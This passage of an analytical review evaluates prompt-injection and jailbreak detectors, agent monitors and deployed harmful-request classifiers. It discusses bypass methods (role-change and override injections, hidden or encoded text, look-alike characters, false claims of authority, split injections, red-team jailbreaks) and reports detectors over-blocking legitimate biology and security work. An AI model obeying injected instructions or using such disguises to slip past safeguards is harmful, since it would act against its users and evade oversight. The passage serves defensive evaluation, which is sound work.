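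Changing the form affects the ranking of detectors much less than changing the test collection did in Liu's study. Kendall's τ between the HTML and Markdown rankings is 0.79.

In Markdown, detection fell by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for injections that give the model a new role, tell it about supposedly available tools, or try to override its preferences. Detectors may recognise a blunt command from its wording alone but rely more on the surrounding markup to tell that a subtler one is out of place. Chen and colleagues also cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters, which may have removed some injections from long pages.

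Markup also seems to help models carrying out a task. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages with 100 different injections, and the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text but only 1.1% on HTML. The HTML figure is misleadingly low because many runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Structured snapshots of the rendered page also had a rate of 1.1% and rarely caused such failures, although they may leave out some hidden text. An application that converts pages to plain text to save tokens may therefore discard evidence that both the detector and the agent could use.

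Screening several text forms of a page catches more attacks than screening one. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of injections in its best single form and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three forms counted. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 9.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for the combination, but for GPT-OSS it must be at least 35%, the model's rate on the accessibility tree alone. If the model's false alarms on the three forms were independent, the combined rate would be about 61%. The operator also pays for three screenings instead of one.

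### Attacks in another language

In 24.4% of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. Chen and colleagues do not report detection rates by language, so the effect of this mismatch on detection is unknown. It might help a detector trained on these pairs, because the attacked page contains a passage in another language that its clean copy lacks.

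The evidence is better for jailbreaks. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a detector from DeBERTa and tested it in English and ten languages with less training data available, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. Trained on English alone, it caught 10.6% of the jailbreaks. Adding machine translations of the training prompts raised this to 98.5%, with a precision of 95.0%. Filtering out translations that had changed the meaning or no longer worked as jailbreaks raised precision to 99.7% but lowered the detection rate to 97.3%.

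The 10.6% figure overstates the problem for ordinary detectors. Jiang and colleagues used a method that trains the model to represent prompts with the same intent similarly, and it seems to have worked badly without translations. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same base model caught 47.3% after training on English alone and 97.0% after training on translations as well. So most of the improvement over ordinary English-only training came from adding translations, which any developer with a translation model could produce.

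Among existing detectors, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 95.1%. General models caught far more of them without special training. GPT-5 caught 99.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them, but their precision was lower, at 91.6% and 85.5%.

Jiang and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the training data. The detector still caught from 83.3% (Burmese) to 100% (Urdu and Javanese) of the jailbreaks in the omitted language, so it had learned something that carries over between languages. The published rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 jailbreaks per language, too few for a precise estimate. The prompts were also translated from an English collection, and native speakers might word their requests differently.

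*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), which covered ten languages and six models, found that lightweight multilingual classifiers could detect unsafe replies, but that their performance varied with the language and the model. An operator therefore needs results for each language used in its users' messages and documents.

### Cleaning the text first

The usual defence against altered characters is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the detector reads it. Unicode's standard procedure merges variants of the same letter but does not change similar-looking letters from different alphabets. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, found that swapping in such letters worked just as well when this procedure was applied. Replacing the swapped letters requires a table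 of look-alikes.

A longer table can reverse more substitutions but also alter more ordinary text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), also about detectors for AI-written text, compared a short, hand-picked table with Unicode's full list. The full list reversed 98% of the substitutions and the short one 62%. But the full list also altered 15% of undisguised documents, compared with 3% for the short one. It caused four of nine detectors to mislabel more human writing as AI-written, while the short table caused no such increase. Detectors for AI-written text may be more sensitive to small changes than injection detectors are, so the effect on false alarms may not carry over, but the damage to ordinary documents is a more general concern.

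*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning the training texts removed disguised examples that the detector could have learned from. The final detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it screens.

Normalisation slows responses only slightly. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web text that AI systems retrieve, it added less than 0.5% to response time, and a fuller cleaning of incoming pages added 3.1%. Normalisation can still miss look-alike letters inside code blocks, according to the study.

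Removing characters can also damage legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which found that models without tools rarely obeyed invisible instructions, warns that deleting every zero-width character would break some Indian scripts and emoji. An operator can limit the damage by cleaning only the detector's copy, but then the agent reads the original text, which the detector never saw.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes examining text before and after cleaning, and raising an alert when cleaning has removed control or formatting characters. It also recommends that the detector and the working model split unusual characters into tokens in the same way. Raising an alert for every change would produce too many false alarms. If cleaning alters 3% of harmless documents and 1% of documents contain attacks, at most a quarter of the alerts would be correct, even if every attack were disguised.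 With the full Unicode list, the figure would be about 6%. A rule limited to invisible characters would probably raise fewer false alarms but would miss look-alike letters.

### Decoding, or distrusting what is hidden

Normalisation does not decode encoded text, so the application has to do that before screening. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for agents that make payments. The scanner recognised attacks with changed or invisible characters on its own, but some kinds of encoded instruction needed a separate decoding step. The study did not test text with several layers of encoding. Screening each decoded passage also takes extra processing and adds another chance of a false alarm. On 50 harmless texts, the scanner's false alarms were concentrated in Hebrew policy text, code blocks and step-by-step tutorials.

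An operator can instead treat any unexplained encoding as suspicious, which takes little computation and doesn't require decoding it. The number of false alarms depends on where the text comes from. Long encoded passages are unusual in personal emails but common in source code, web links and embedded images. Detectors already flag many harmless records because of their format.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign in a similar way. Web pages have many legitimate reasons to hide text, such as closed menus and descriptions for screen readers, so hidden text alone is a better reason to run a second check than to block the page. Checking for hidden text would also miss many attacks. Only about 8% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are in places such as hidden text, comments, form fields and data attributes, although BrowseSafe++ favoured visible injections by requiring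 each one to appear in the screenshot.

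## Can intent be recognised when the wording looks ordinary?

Unlike disguised attacks, some attacks have nothing odd in their wording. Suppose an accounts clerk has an agent that handles email, and the clerk receives a message asking them to forward the latest invoice to a certain address. This is an ordinary request if it comes from the clerk's manager, but probably an attempt to get hold of company information if it comes from a stranger. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the sentence gives both the same score. Because ties count half, its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5, however capable the model is.

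The label also depends on what the user asked for. If the clerk wanted only a summary of the inbox, the agent should mention the manager's request but not forward the invoice. It should forward the invoice if the clerk told it to handle whatever the manager needs today. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system that reads it. Three of its nine properties depend on the user's request, including whether the attack is on the same topic as that request.

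Knowing who sent an instruction is not enough to tell whether it is legitimate. A mail system can check that a message came from the manager's account, but a thief may have broken into that account. Even the real manager has no authority over the clerk's personal savings. As Chang and colleagues put it, a trusted source can still contain instructions that nobody authorised.

### The comparison with social engineering

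OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of breaking into their computers. Some companies sell "AI firewalls" that classify incoming text as an attack or regular input. According to OpenAI, these usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email claimed that the recipient's assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

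OpenAI published no detection rates to support this, and one email is weak evidence. Almost all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the public web were open attempts to override the model's task, but their phrase search would have missed an email like OpenAI's. The two accounts are compatible in any case, because Khodayari and colleagues counted the most common attacks, while OpenAI described the most effective ones.

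Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested part of the claim in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* by building 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, while the other had a neutral clause, such as a remark that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither version used typical injection vocabulary. The first Prompt Guard told the versions apart with an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and Prompt Guard 2 reached 0.59.

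This result is less damaging to the detectors than it sounds, because it shows that the two detectors don't detect claims of authority, which is a little different from missing attacks. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to flag explicit attempts to override instructions, and these emails contain none. The clause also didn't determine whether the assistant should reply. For both versions, replying was right if the user had asked for replies and wrong if the user had asked only for a summary.

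Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, this time with the user's request. The model replied to more than 97% of them when the user had asked for replies, and to about half when the user had asked only for a summary. In the summary case, a one-clause false claim of authority raised the reply rate only slightly, from 49.8% to 54.0%, so the model replied too often even without the claim.

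Some evidence suggests that openly hostile wording can work against an attacker. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that adding an injection to a social-engineering attack made most agents more vulnerable but made Claude Opus 4.6 more resistant, apparently because the model recognised the injection and became more cautious. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models followed injections more often when the injections sought a wrong or harmful variation on the user's task than when they sought something unrelated.

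### Results by the attacker's goal

If detectors mainly respond to signs of danger or to commanding language, they should struggle with injections that ask for something harmless. Liu's results on BIPIA support this. BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups by goal, one of which asks the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 93% of the attacks in this group and the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, but no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

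PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA material, is the exception. Its score shows that something in the text distinguishes these injections from the material around them, perhaps only a sudden change of subject. But PIGuard's 2% on AgentDojo suggests that it mostly learned what BIPIA's insertions look like.

The other detectors missed different kinds of attack. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that try to change how the model answers the user's own question, but only 16% of the "active" code attacks. The judge based on Qwen2.5 7B caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. Running both might cover more kinds of attack, though Liu didn't test the combination and the operator would get the false alarms of both.

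If a detector misses an instruction to do a harmless, unrelated task, the worst result for the user is usually a spoiled answer, so an operator might reasonably accept a low score on this group of attacks. They are still a fairly clean test of whether a detector recognises an instruction that lacks authority, because they contain little else for it to recognise.

### Telling the detector what the user wants

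Liu's two judges were given the user's request. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent tests, fewer than Horizon-Labs, which reads only the tool output. Liu did not run the judges without the request, so it is unclear how much the request helped them.

A direct before-and-after comparison exists for one small classifier. Sheltron can accept a second text marked as the user's goal, although its documentation doesn't describe this use.

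| Sheltron | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, AgentDojo | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives, AgentDojo | 20.1% | 9.0% |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives, τ-bench | 95.2% | 65.4% |
| Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged at the default threshold | 4.4% | 69.7% |

Adding the user's request improved the AUROC, which also covers thresholds that no operator would use, but made every other result in the table worse. Sheltron had probably never learned to use a user's request, so this failure is weak evidence against giving context to a detector that has learned to use it.

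Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, *AlignSentinel*, that sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no relevant instructions. It separates the first two because tools often return useful instructions. A grammar checker, for example, may advise a writing assistant to simplify its sentences, and a detector that flags every instruction would block that advice.

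Like Attention Tracker, this detector uses attention weights from the model that does the user's work, but it uses every attention head instead of a selected few. For example, a tool output of 200 tokens and a user request of 20 form 4,000 token pairs, and each head supplies one number per pair. In the better of two versions, a small neural network processes the list of numbers for each pair, and the detector averages the 4,000 results and picks a class. This works because the attention weights from a text to the user's request tend to be lower when the text contains conflicting instructions.

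Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples for 80 agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping, and tested AlignSentinel on agents it had not trained on. For injections in tool outputs, its average miss rate and false-positive rate were both about 2% or lower. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of them, depending on the field. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so they may share a style that made the test easier. AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, which is better evidence because another group created that test. Like Attention Tracker, though, AlignSentinel needs access to the model's internals.

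A malicious instruction can also fit the user's task. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, an email with new bank details for the supplier is relevant, but a thief may have written it. The agent would then make the expected payment to the thief's account, and no unexpected tool call would reveal the attack. Chang and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks contain relatively few attacks that stay on topic and change only the content of an expected action. AlignSentinel also provides little evidence about such attacks, because Jia and colleagues wrote their conflicting instructions to pull the model away from the user's task.

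### Waiting to see what the agent does

An injection in an email does no harm until the agent acts on it, and by then a detector has more evidence to use. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) studies about 460,000 messages from a public contest to attack an email assistant. The records show whether the assistant retrieved each message, the message passed the defences, the assistant called its email tool, and the resulting email had the content and recipient the attacker wanted. Only 0.72% of the submissions succeeded at every step.

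Hashmi and colleagues trained a predictor for each step on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second. Predicting whether a message that had passed the defences would lead to a tool call gave an F1 of 0.05. Predicting whether a tool call would go to the attacker's chosen address gave 0.94. They conclude that the later steps are easier to predict, but their AUROC values don't support this, because the value was lower for the address (0.63) than for the tool call (0.70). The high F1 may only mean that most tool calls went to the attacker's address. If 89% did, predicting that outcome every time would give an F1 of 0.94.

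Their complete detector also checks whether a retrieved email asks for an action that the user didn't request. With the threshold set for few false alarms, these checks raised the average F1 over five test collections from 0.35 to 0.41, a gain within the variation between repeated runs. Performance on BIPIA improved greatly, but the detection rate on Nvidia's collection of attacks fell from 12% to 2%. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted as a judge, caught 75% of the Nvidia attacks with a similar false-positive rate. Hashmi and colleagues also examined a sample of errors from the contest's second phase and found that 44% were missed attacks, many of which looked like ordinary messages confirming a meeting.

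Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, got much clearer results by judging the agent's actions. They tested monitors, which are detectors that follow a conversation as it unfolds, on agent runs that all contained an injection. They counted a run as harmful only if the agent obeyed the injection. A monitor that read everything so far and rated the agent's latest action had an AUROC of 0.985. When the same model instead rated the intent of the tasks in the conversation, its AUROC was 0.52, presumably because the hostile text was there whether or not the agent obeyed it.

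In 95% of the harmful runs, the first monitor raised its first alarm after the agent had committed to the injected task and no later than the tool call that carried it out. That leaves very little time, so the system has to hold each tool call until the monitor has finished. The attacks also came from AgentDojo, and bluntly told the agent to do something unrelated to its task. A payment to the wrong account during a task that called for a payment would look much less suspicious.

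### Harmful requests with an innocent explanation

Ordinary wording causes a similar problem when the user may be the attacker. A locksmith's apprentice, a locked-out tenant and a burglar could all ask how to open a common type of lock without its key, and the same answer would serve all three. Such knowledge is often called dual-use. The burglar could claim to be an apprentice, and a chatbot usually has no way to check.

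Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a formal argument about unverifiable claims in an agent's input, and it applies just as well to a user's stated purpose. Consider two situations in which the system has exactly the same information. In one the claim is true and helping is right, and in the other it is false and helping does harm. The system can't tell them apart, so it must help with the same probability *h* in both. It then lets the harmful request through with probability *h* and wrongly refuses the legitimate one with probability 1 − *h*:

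miss rate + false-positive rate = *h* + (1 − *h*) = 1

Flipping a coin would do equally well. More caution reduces the number of malicious instructions missed only by increasing the number of harmless ones flagged.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that such pairs occur in every application. Extra evidence can distinguish the two cases in a pair. A company's assistant could look up whether the person asking works in the security team, but a public chatbot rarely has such records. Its provider can instead judge how much damage the answer could do and how many people have a good reason to want it. This gives a workable rule for what to refuse, but the apprentice and the burglar would get the same response.

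### Harm spread over several requests

More context clearly helps monitors detect a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues tested this on 582 harmful conversations, each split into three to thirteen requests, and on a set of harmless conversations. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

A monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations. Given the whole conversation, a monitor that judged the combined intent of the requests caught 96%, and one that judged the agent's latest action caught 94%. A conversation counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point.

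Pramod and colleagues then checked whether the first alarm came at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. Monitors that judged actions met this standard in only 33% to 50% of the harmful conversations. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, so 94% is the fairer measure of how often these monitors would have stopped the user. But many of the early alarms were triggered by harmless preparatory steps, and an operator who acted on them would be stopping people on suspicion.

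That suspicion also leads monitors to flag conversations in which the agent did nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused the first harmful step. With most of the models they tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. An operator might want to know about these users because they did ask for something harmful, but there was no longer a harmful action to stop.

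If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the false-positive rate were 10%, only about 1% of even the best monitor's alarms would be correct. The conversations were artificial, with one language model playing both the agent and its tools. Pramod and colleagues say good results on them do not show how a monitor would perform against a determined adversary. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time also can't connect a user's requests across conversations.

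An injection can also be split into parts. Chang and colleagues describe a documented attack on the coding agent Devin in which two web pages each supplied part of the instructions. Most detectors screen each tool output separately, so they never check both parts together.

### False content with no instruction

Some harmful text contains no instruction. A hotel's web page might give a false cancellation policy that leads an agent to book a room its user would have rejected. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena* that an injection can amount to disinformation when the attacker's task matches the user's, and that many defences then fail. For example, if the user asks what a document says about a product's safety, the attacker only has to put a false answer in the document.

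Researchers disagree about whether this is still prompt injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) puts false or misleading information in a separate category, because indirect injection "depends on instructions embedded in external content". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to defining injections as instructions hidden in data. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is normal, and whether it is an attack depends on whether the approval is real. A definition based on whom the model follows doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because an agent misled by a false cancellation policy is still trying to serve its user, even though someone else has determined the result.

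The meaning of a detection rate depends on which definition is used. Under the narrow one, a detector has to find instructions that don't belong, which is difficult but can be done from the text and the user's request. AlignSentinel uses the narrow definition and treats a tool output that only provides information as harmless, so by its own labels it would be correct to pass an invoice with a thief's account number. Under the broad definition, passing that invoice is a miss, and catching it requires facts from outside the text, such as the company's own record of the supplier's bank details.

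## How well does screening for harmful requests work in deployed systems?

The strongest published case for detection comes from screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is a narrower task than screening everything an agent reads. Anthropic has used detectors since 2025 to keep its models from giving detailed help with these weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a detector can recognise them without knowing anything about the user. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which also published many of the outside testers' findings.

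Anthropic trained the first version, Constitutional Classifiers, on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a contest with prizes for breaking them, participants found one universal jailbreak.

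### The red-teamers' test

Cunningham and colleagues found more by running a series of contests for red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Contestants received eight questions about these weapons and tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. For each question, a language model wrote a checklist based on an undefended model's answer. An answer was a success if it scored at least half as many checklist points as the undefended model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was classed as "high-risk".

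| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe and classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

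The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, dates from January 2026 and protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop, and none that got the model to answer all eight questions. The system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, so it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

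One high-risk attack is too few to show that the final system is the most robust of the four. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The gap between the final system and the two in the middle could easily be due to chance. The four systems also protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions for the last two contests. The hours spent on attacks are better evidence of robustness than the ranking, because people trying to win a large prize worked for a long time and found very little.

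Even so, a contest can only reveal the weaknesses its participants can find. Contestants never got all eight answers out of the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What the success criterion leaves out

Anthropic's main claim for the final system is that no attack drew answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an undefended model's. An attack that worked on seven questions would be consistent with this claim, and so would one that gave 45% of the detail on all eight. The one high-risk attack must have worked on six or seven questions.

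The published counts exclude attacks that worked on five questions or fewer. Anthropic had also reduced the prizes for these less general attacks, so contestants had less reason to look for or report them. These gaps matter if an attacker is missing only one step of a plan, because one good answer would then be enough.

There is still a sensible argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, because building such a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step has more work to do and more chances of getting caught. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on graduate-level science questions, using two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the older detectors. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two attacks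 worried them, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

### One refusal in 2,000

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which a detector scored a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the rate on "harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates should be nearly equal, because nearly all queries are presumably harmless. Neither rate measures false positives specifically among people who ask about biology.

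Most of Claude's users never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so the refusals probably fall on a small part of the traffic. If a subject makes up a share *s* of all queries and every refusal falls within it, then

refusal rate within the subject = 0.05% / *s*

The detector would refuse at most 5% of the questions on that subject if *s* were 1%, and at most half if *s* were 0.1%. Some of the refused questions would be real attacks, but a biologist could still be refused far more often than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

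In its summary, Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new rate is about a third lower than that, and both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

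In June 2026 Anthropic extended this approach to much broader subjects. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and gave Fable 5, the public version, additional detectors for subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a detector is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions where this happens at under 5%. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.05%, which counts single queries, because a session may contain dozens of queries.

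Anthropic set the detectors to flag many requests it believed were harmless. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who shifts the detector's judgement slightly should still end up inside the margin, with an answer that does little harm.

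For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published a list of what the detectors should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
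| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that, in the second category, legitimate work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and who authorised it. A detector can't check either from the text, so Fable 5 blocks these requests for everyone. Much of what the system blocks is therefore identified by the type of task, with no attempt to detect malicious intent, and Anthropic accepts that many of the people affected are security professionals.

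### Biology at launch and after August

At launch, the blocked area covered almost all of biology. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam collection to Fable 5, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The detectors blocked all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

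With only fifteen questions per subject, the percentages are rough, but the differences between subjects are far too large to be due to chance. Detectors that interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions also blocked every question on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. These blocks hardly counted as mistakes under Anthropic's rules at the time, because the company intended to block nearly everything in biology.

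The same detectors got in the way of organisations that measure what models can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes several that could not fully evaluate Fable 5:

- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.
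- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.

Vals AI also published two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the detectors must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions on an ordinary academic test. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test for a different reason, Anthropic's requirement to keep all prompts for 30 days.

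Vals AI's result for cybersecurity seems to conflict with the exam test, where the detectors let through all 15 computer security questions. But the exam questions cover concepts, and the detectors may respond mainly to practical tasks.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology detector. To do this, it had rewritten the detector's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the detector on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology handoffs to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could then explain lab results and help with clinical questions, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

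If the revised detector still catches everything it should, at most 15% of the launch version's biology alarms were on requests that Anthropic still wants to block, and many of those would have come from legitimate researchers. Anthropic says it verified that the new detector "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate from before or after the change. Without those rates, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in alarms came from a more accurate detector and how much came from Anthropic accepting more risk.

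### Official and outside tests of the cyber safeguards

Outsiders have tested the cybersecurity detectors more openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, released with the model, includes findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Within a few hours, the institute's red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious agent task, but they could not reliably complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took.

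Anthropic wrote in the same document that it expected the detectors to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute first succeeded within hours, so the detectors fell short if any successful attack counts as a failure. However, answers to single questions are less useful to an attacker than an agent that carries out a whole operation.

Fable 5 did far better in another outside partner's test, complying with none of the harmful single requests. This partner used 30 jailbreaks that were already public, while the institute's staff developed their own, so resisting known methods evidently did not mean the model could resist new ones.

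The public contest for Fable 5's cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Contestants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single task, both among the simpler ones. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 protected by similar detectors, and they couldn't automate their attacks heavily or go back a step after a block. Only a private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

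Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task. It could backtrack and split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Each model had its normal safeguards, so the new detectors made a large difference. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, found a method that led Opus 4.8, with an earlier version of the Fable safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the method to the launch version took five days.

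Detection can also come late in a long task. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working exploits, the detectors flagged 407 of 410 runs (99%), but only after 27 turns on average. The model may have done some useful work by then.

### The suspension and the new classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

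Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every other model the company tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It says the method reached only the safety margin, where the detectors block routine defensive work as a precaution. The company is assessing its own product, but the comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of how much an attacker would gain.

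Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, according to Anthropic, that both were "extraordinarily strong", but there is no published error rate to accompany that judgement. The 99% figure covers only one known technique that the classifier was built to stop, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

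The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Some security staff had already encountered false alarms in June. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed off his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so some of these handoffs were errors by the company's definition.

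Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the same biology safeguards and fewer unintended blocks in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 was. However, Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin again because the new model is more capable. It reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the highest of five levels on a severity scale it proposed after the suspension. That does not rule out a jailbreak one level down. Reporting no critical jailbreak also differs from reporting "no universal jailbreak", a phrase that had meant different things for Fable 5 and for the eight weapons questions.

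### Why a defined list of harms helps

Detectors for harmful requests seem to do better than injection detectors, although nobody has compared the two on the same test. One likely reason is that Anthropic can write down what it wants to block. With a written list, a developer can generate training examples for each entry and for similar harmless material, and experts can correct the list when the detector blocks too much. Injections are harder to list because they can contain any instruction an agent is able to carry out, and the same instruction may be legitimate when it comes from someone else.

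The detector can also catch a harmful request by checking the reply, which has to contain the dangerous information, even if in disguise, whereas a successful injection may produce nothing more suspicious than an email to an unfamiliar address. The loss of capability from disguising an attack also matters less for injections. An attack that halves a model's score on graduate-level science may ruin its advice on weapons, but forwarding an email takes very little skill.

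The same focus means that Anthropic's cyber detectors don't cover other harms, such as fraud or scams that involve no malware. In the first system card's test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% with its detectors active, and Mythos 5 did so for 97.1% without them. The additional detectors made no measurable difference to how the models handled harmful requests in general, so that depends on the model's own training.

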